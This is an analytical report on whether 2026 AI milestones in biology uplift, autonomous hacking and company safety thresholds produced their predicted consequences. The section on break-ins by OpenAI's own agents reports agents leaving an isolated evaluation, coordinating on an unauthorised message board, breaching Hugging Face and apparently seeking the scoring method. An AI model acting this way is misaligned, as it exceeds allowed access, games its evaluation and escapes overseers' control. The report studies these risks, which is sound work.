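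In the AI group, 60 people had requested materials. If all of them had received good advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have produced the virus, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even at 32%, most of the group would have failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial to show a larger benefit. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so we cannot yet judge how large the benefit is for current systems.

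Trials like this will usually be out of date by the time they are published. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running, according to a post by one of its researchers (METR, 2026). The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and cost $1.9 million. The post suggests running new trials about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still informative.

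### Hands-on skill and materials

People who doubt that AI will soon enable amateur bioweapons often point to tacit knowledge, the skill that experts have but find hard to put into words. There is some historical support for this view, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s and still failed to make an effective biological weapon. The laboratory trial also supports it somewhat. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping them.

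In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio reply that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, and can learn to follow a whole procedure or recognise common failures within weeks or months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only the basic skills. They add that basic competence is common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

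The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Most people failed the other two core tasks after up to 156 hours in the laboratory, but that is only about four weeks of full-time work, and many might have succeeded with a few more months. Biology graduates are a less convincing example, because they had teachers and a malicious beginner might not.

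The disagreement therefore depends on which skills a weapon would require. If basic technique is enough, a persistent beginner with a good AI adviser could become dangerous fairly soon. If the work also requires expert judgement, the beginner would have to get that from the model, and models are still uneven at it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met only about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so the weakness may not last. The test has just 20 tasks and marks answers against what the laboratory decided, which may not always have been the only good choice.

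Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the barrier is falling. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real risks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

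Automation could also replace some manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the equipment, so the person making the request needs much less practical skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its failures, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells.

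The trial supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain and which even excellent advice does not provide. Its participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project, and their harmless virus was easier to make than influenza. In other respects the trial may have understated the danger, because a determined person could work for longer than eight weeks, recruit helpers and learn to use the models better than the AI group did, about 40% of whom never showed a model a photograph of their work.

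Forecasters seem to think these other obstacles matter. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a future trial found that half of novices with AI could complete the core tasks, instead of about 5%. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, so a tenfold increase in laboratory success raised the estimated risk only about fourfold.

Whichever side is right about tacit knowledge, mandatory screening of DNA orders would add to those obstacles, as Karnofsky recognised. But one supplier that skipped the checks could undo much of the protection.

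## Autonomous hacking and cyberattacks

A cyberattack requires no laboratory, living cells or DNA supplier, so few of the obstacles a novice would face in making a biological weapon apply to hacking. A model that can break into a defended network by itself would also remove most of the need for skill. Harm should therefore follow this milestone sooner than it follows a high score on a virology test.

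Many people expected criminals and hostile states to use AI's ability to find software flaws for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which it uses its models to find such flaws and report them to developers. It warned that attackers with the same ability could hijack systems, disrupt operations or steal data. Others feared a "vulnpocalypse", in which AI would uncover many new flaws and attackers would exploit them on a mass scale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

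### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes the obstacles that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish. Roughly, a High model lets attackers do much more of what skilled people already do, while a Critical model can do what very few people can.

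OpenAI promises not to deploy a model it rates High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model it rates Critical, it also promises safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

### From a small network to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, with a planted way in. Taking it over fully involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

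That summer OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and on 1 September it gave Astra that rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". The improvement is big, but it is not strong evidence that Astra can defeat the best-protected real systems.

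AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provided evidence for the other route to Critical. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, imitates a company doing sensitive research. It follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to remain difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed in all 12 attempts only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 75%.

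Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. The network had automatic security controls, but no staff watched for intruders or tried to remove them. A setup mistake gave the models access to more internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, though without any login details. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

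The test's lack of security staff is probably its most important limitation. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline figure from the fastest run, but reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours. A competent team might notice an intruder in that time.

Cost would not stop many attackers. The median successful run cost about $168, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 of them. Getting hold of a model without safeguards is harder. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each request were an independent try, someone who made ten would still get help from Astra at least once with probability

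$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker.

### More known flaws and more exploited ones

The public record of software vulnerabilities had gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

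If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share that are exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

The share of flaws that were exploited fell between 2025 and 2026. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, about 1.8% of a total just under 50,000 (VulnCheck, 2026). At 1.4%, the first 100,000 flaws of 2026 would include 1,400 exploited ones, which is 58% more than in 2025, a large rise but well short of double.

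VulnCheck calculates the "share" by dividing the number of flaws first known to be exploited in a period by the number published in that period. This is not the fraction of newly published flaws that attackers exploited, because over half of the 884 exploited flaws dated from before 2025.

Other counts, including VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*), also show exploitation growing more slowly than discovery. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, compared disclosures with the US government's list of exploited flaws and found that disclosures had doubled while exploited flaws had risen 37%, according to the journalist Martin Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. KBY Technologies (2026), in *CISA KEV 2026*, counted 324 additions to the same government list by 27 November, against 224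 in 2025. Google's own, much shorter list contained 141 exploited flaws for January to August, after 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

| Count | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 against previous six months | +45% | +10% |
| Cisco Talos | October 2026 report against a year earlier | +105% | +37% |
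| US government list | 2026 to 27 November against 2025 | not given | +45% |
| Google | Monthly average, January to August 2026 against 2025 | not given | +67% |

One reason for the gap is that attackers already had far more software flaws available than they used. A third of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons. An attacker who can get into thousands of neglected websites gains little from another ten thousand flaws in other software. Propagandists likewise had more false stories available than they used before language models arrived.

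Garrity concludes that people have overhyped the danger of AI-discovered flaws. Attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one of those.

These figures are weak evidence about attackers' use of AI. They cover flaws that defenders found and announced, and a criminal who finds one with AI will not credit the model. A better sign would be a rise in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. VulnCheck's closest measure is the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day the flaws were published. That share fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, and the number of such flaws fell from about 128 per half-year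 to 116. So Garrity is probably right that attackers were not yet using AI to find many new flaws by June. But Astra did not get its Critical rating until September, so first-half data cannot show what models like it will do.

A count of exploited flaws also misses the effect that Zero Energy suggests, because an attacker can use a single flaw against one company or ten thousand. If AI agents can handle the long work of moving through a network, the same criminals could attack many more victims without exploiting any additional flaws. The increase would show up in ransomware cases and financial losses, but full-year totals will not be available until 2027. Even those totals will be late and incomplete, since companies can take months to discover a break-in and many never report it.

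### Faster discovery and slow patching

Defenders benefit from the same models. AI testing found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 UK government departments (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). Once a flaw is fixed everywhere, attackers can no longer use it. Talos researchers expect the surge in discoveries to level off after AI has worked through old code, though programmers, and increasingly AI, keep writing code with new flaws.

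Discovering a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix, and announcing it shows attackers where to look. An AI agent at the research company Hacktron found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which companies use to control access to their systems. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups within a week. Google's researchers think hackers may find AI more useful for attacking flaws that already have a patch than for discovering new ones. If so, some of the flaws that attackers exploit with AI will be ones that defenders found and announced.

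Attackers are getting faster by most measures. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future said in Carrier Management (2026) that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). VulnCheck's median time to exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. It is much longer because it includes old flaws that attackers start exploiting months or years later.

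Defenders are slower, taking a median of 32 days to install a patch, according to Verizon's report on data breaches as cited by the security vendor Mondoo. If attackers start using a flaw $A$ days after its publication and an organisation patches it after $P$ days, the organisation is exposed for $P - A$ days. When $P$ is 32, the fall in $A$ from three days to one lengthens the exposure from 29 days to 31, or about 7%. Patching within three days would cut it from 31 days to two. For flaws that already have a patch, then, slow patching causes most of the danger, and the attackers' extra speed matters mainly to organisations that patch quickly.

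The growing number of discoveries makes quick patching harder. Google counted 5,045 new vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. If 1% of them affected an organisation that patched each one after 32 days, it would have had about 52 unpatched flaws at any time in January and 111 in August. To get back to 52, it would have to patch each flaw in about 15 days while handling twice as many patches. Attackers would ignore most of those flaws, so if the organisation could identify the few dangerous ones, it could do nearly as well by fixing them first.

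Governments now want much faster patching. The US cybersecurity agency tells federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as the Zero Energy result, urging organisations to respond to the new models. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC wants them to connect fewer systems to the internet and patch in hours.

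Patching cannot help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Of the flaws that ransomware groups used in 2025, 56.4% were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them. A model that made such flaws easy to find could increase ransomware attacks even if every organisation installed patches immediately. Defenders could prevent this only by finding the flaws first, which is the aim of Project Glasswing.

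### Break-ins by OpenAI's own agents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards because it intended them to stay inside an isolated test environment. Carrier Management reports that the break-in took hours, while a human would probably have needed weeks.

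After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly interested in learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, and less interested in stealing the answers.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Google said in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test, according to the news site The Record.

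These incidents show that the ability extends beyond simulations, which Zero Energy could not show, because Hugging Face was a real company and nobody had prepared it as a target. OpenAI says the agents did this without Astra, the model it later rated Critical.

Criminals are usually slowed down by having to obtain a capable model and get past its safeguards. The incidents also avoided this step, because a developer's agents already run on capable models, and in the Hugging Face case the developer had removed the safeguards. Most warnings about AI hacking concerned what people would do with a model after its release, but a rule that applies only at release would not have covered an evaluation inside OpenAI.

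### A provisional verdict

The rise in exploited security flaws in 2026 was smaller than predicted. Exploitation grew by perhaps about half, while the number of known flaws doubled. The first well-known autonomous attacks were accidents during testing, in which developers' own agents broke into systems, and hardly anyone had expected them to happen that way. It is too early to judge whether criminals and states will do much more damage with models as capable as Astra.

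VulnCheck's count for the second half of the year could change the first of these verdicts. Its figures imply that about 35,000 flaws became public in the first half, which leaves about 65,000 between July and mid-November. If the exploited share stayed at 1.4%, attackers began exploiting about 900 flaws in those four and a half months, compared with 495 in the previous six. That would mean exploitation had started to keep pace with discovery, whereas a count near 500 would mean attackers were still ignoring nearly all of the additional flaws.

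The figures to watch for wider damage are the number of ransomware victims, insured losses and the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days. A sharp rise in victims without a similar rise in exploited flaws would suggest that AI agents were carrying out more of each attack. If the median patch time fell from 32 days to a few, damage might stay low because defenders had acted on the warnings, and *was prevented* would then be a reasonable verdict.

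Two more test results would matter before any of those figures are available. The first would come from AISI repeating Zero Energy with a security team on duty, which would show whether Astra can take over a network against active defenders. The second would be the first success by an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

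## What AI companies did when their own thresholds were crossed

Unlike the forecasts about radiologists, lawyers and hackers, which depended on how other people would react to a milestone, an if-then commitment is a company's prediction of its own behaviour. The company controls the response, so the promised safeguards should arrive soon after a model crosses the capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to act on such commitments since May 2025. They usually took some action, but seldom with proof that a model had crossed the threshold, and both have revised their commitments in that time.

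### Precautionary safeguards for biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model could give such help. In one of its trials, participants' plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% with Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet.

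Anthropic's safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that checked users' messages and Claude's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of weapons material. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights. One required a second person to approve access, and another limited how fast data could leave the servers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights, which are a large file.

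OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and carry out tasks. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a monitor in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model judged them. OpenAI made the same precautionary argument in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it rated High for hacking.

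The most striking public result, o3's win over expert virologists in April 2025, had not triggered any of this, and OpenAI had rated o3 below High. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied on its own judgement of several tests, none of them decisive. The laboratory trial with novices later found little benefit from models of that summer, so both companies probably acted before their models were as dangerous as the thresholds describe. A precaution should come before the danger, and this one had few drawbacks for the companies beyond some wrongly refused questions.

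The response followed in both cases, though Anthropic's was weaker than it looked. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to protect the weights from employees who already had access to the systems that handle them. In August 2026 Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that no one at the company had noticed for eleven months, according to a security specialist's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". In May 2025 an outsider could have confirmed that Anthropic had kept its promise without knowing whether the safeguards worked.

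### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Since 2023, Anthropic's policy had included a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and a later version allowed the company to lower its standards if a competitor passed a threshold without adequate protection. Many readers still took the promise as a firm commitment to pause even if competitors did not.

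Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic divided its policy into measures it would take regardless of what others did and stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that they were ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and a detailed Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

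Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments, had since joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He gave his reasons in a personal post. He argued that the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies carried on. He also thought the old requirements had distorted safety work, because staff had to satisfy rules written years earlier instead of doing whatever would lower the risk most. Finally, he and others had designed these commitments in 2023 partly as a trial run for laws that would bind every company, but those laws had not followed, so each company was bound only by its own commitments. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not back out of them.

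The regulation that passed was more limited than hoped. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and explain any major change within 30 days. It lets the companies choose their own thresholds and doesn't require any of them to stop development.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign for society's preparedness. He worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Other critics objected that a promise to pause unilaterally matters only when competitors won't pause, so Anthropic would defeat the promise's purpose by dropping it for that reason. They also pointed out that people had joined the company, or defended it to policymakers, partly because of the old commitments.

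Karnofsky's argument is strong if rivals are only a few months behind, because one company's pause would then barely delay dangerous systems. But the argument was nearly as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and was not even in the lead. The critics are right that the reversal should lower confidence in future promises of this kind. It also means nobody will learn whether Anthropic would have kept this one.

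Some early evidence on the replacements comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which reports that the company met one goal about three months early. The goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that finds ways round the company's weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reports that it finished in October 2026, based on its own comparison with bounties it had run between April and September.

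The Risk Reports had a worse start. In February Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The outside review was useful, which counts in favour of the new system, but METR published it in May, about three months after the model's release.

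### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised something closer to a pause. If a model reached the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

OpenAI paused some internal work in August 2026, when it could not yet rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for hacking. It gave Astra that rating on 1 September, then released the model with restrictions on its strongest hacking functions and rewrote the framework.

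The pause is the most notable step because it interrupted OpenAI's own use of the model, not just its sale. The Hugging Face break-in in July had shown that the danger before release was real. But OpenAI paused only "some internal work", while its 2025 wording promised to stop "further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A short, partial pause could still satisfy that wording if OpenAI specified those safeguards before resuming.

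The restricted release fits the usual pattern of safeguards in exchange for deployment, so that part of the response *followed*. The halt is better described as *came smaller*, because someone who read in 2025 that OpenAI would stop developing a Critical model would probably not have expected the public to be using one soon after the rating. OpenAI also rewrote the framework during the same episode, so anyone checking whether it kept its word has to decide which version to use.

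Astra was a clearer case than the two biology ratings. OpenAI rated the model Critical outright, rather than only treating it as Critical as a precaution. The test results available in September were mixed, but the Zero Energy result in December supported the rating.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. Anthropic could build a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could observe or expect a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that they make two years' usual progress in one.

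For the doubling to count, Anthropic must compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help, so that a slow year in the past can't make ordinary progress look like a doubling. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

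Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the code was of the same quality. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, progress may not have doubled, because experiments also need computing power, which agents don't supply. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of researchers' output, for example, doubling output makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and output would have to quadruple for progress to be twice as fast.

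Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered models up to 15 July and included a revised threshold. By then Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models, so it had to rely more on estimates of the overall trend. It reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less sure in the private version it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low but still called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which would mean making two years of ordinary progress in one year and about six days. "Less than 2" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate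 was to two, and METR said "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe the risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

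On 5 November, METR published two assessments. In the narrower one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

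The wider assessment is the best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

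The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed that scale 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7. Adding models from every developer lowered it to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

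METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in a factor of 1.9, and alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the acceleration, so this condition seems easily met. It is uncertain whether the acceleration has reached a factor of two, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

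METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence that most influenced METR. The stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is sensible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the risk worse, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on material that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which is also where AI gains in programming have come first.

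In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the new model's abilities and risks dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and thought the model was not close to replacing the research staff. The next day it submitted *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The amendment also removed an earlier line saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

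The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. Acting on expectations also makes sense here, because benchmark trends lag behind the progress they measure. But a forecast is harder to check than a test score. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR was not allowed to publish the forecasts it saw. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the filing and said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

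Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a potential investor was more likely to learn of the crossing than someone who followed the company's safety publications. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that the company would otherwise lose to rivals. A company with that plan can present the crossing as both a danger and a sign of success, so the news was not plainly bad for investors.

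Under its policy, Anthropic plans several measures at this threshold, none of which is a pause. It aims to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats from insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and further Risk Reports with outside review. Another measure, better internal testing of safeguards, largely repeats the roadmap goal that Anthropic had completed in October. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of its own determination, so it is too early to judge its response.

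### The delay announced on 30 November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for slower progress on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

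Amodei's follow-up essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and described a more concrete step. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei also mentioned paused launches among the company's voluntary practices, but this delay was to training rather than release.

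No public evidence ties this delay to the threshold. According to Lotz, Amodei's main reasons were to secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, and he said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted it. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he presents the company's voluntary actions as a demonstration of its belief in five principles for future laws:

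- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a managed pace for the most advanced models

Anthropic's list of measures for the threshold includes no such delay, but it does include better security, so the determination of 10 November may have influenced the decision. It seems at least as likely that the same faster progress led to both, since it worried Amodei in September, well before the filing.

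Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, they improve as much in six weeks as they used to in about twelve. Anthropic would have lost that much progress only if all its research had stopped, but the delay applied to the pretraining of one model.

He also announced that, as a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves future models. With four such models a year, the waits would add up to eight weeks, during which researchers could presumably still use the previous model. Amodei calls this a small first step. The wait would become a serious limit only once each new model greatly sped up work on the next one.

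Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would take no step on its own to slow the frontier except admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic had slowed it modestly on its own. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practices that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate", and argues that by racing towards superintelligence, the company encourages others to do the same. Amodei still considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

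In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, but in November it delayed a model unilaterally even though its policy did not require it to. A reader would have had little success predicting a pause from the old policy's wording or a delay from the new one's.

### Who decided

In every case, the company that built the models decided whether they had crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official responsible for the scaling policy have made the decision. METR had unusual access to Anthropic and published its disagreement, but it could not overrule the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves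 on safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly quicker to treat their thresholds as crossed than one would expect. Both applied their biology safeguards without proof, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating while test results were still mixed, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met before it had attributed the crossing to any model. An exception was Anthropic's wording in August, just under the threshold, which fits the expectation that companies would deny a crossing for as long as possible.

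The burden a response places on a company explains this better than the company's honesty does. Blocking questions about weapons loses a company few customers, and declaring that research has sped up commits Anthropic mainly to recording, testing and reporting. A long halt in development would be a far greater burden. Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt before anyone could invoke it. After rating a model Critical, OpenAI paused only part of its work and then released the model.

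## Why consequences failed, came late or took another form

The nine cases differ in which step between the milestone and the predicted consequence failed. Each row gives the main prediction, the step that looks weakest on present evidence, and the verdict.

| Case | Prediction | Weakest link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
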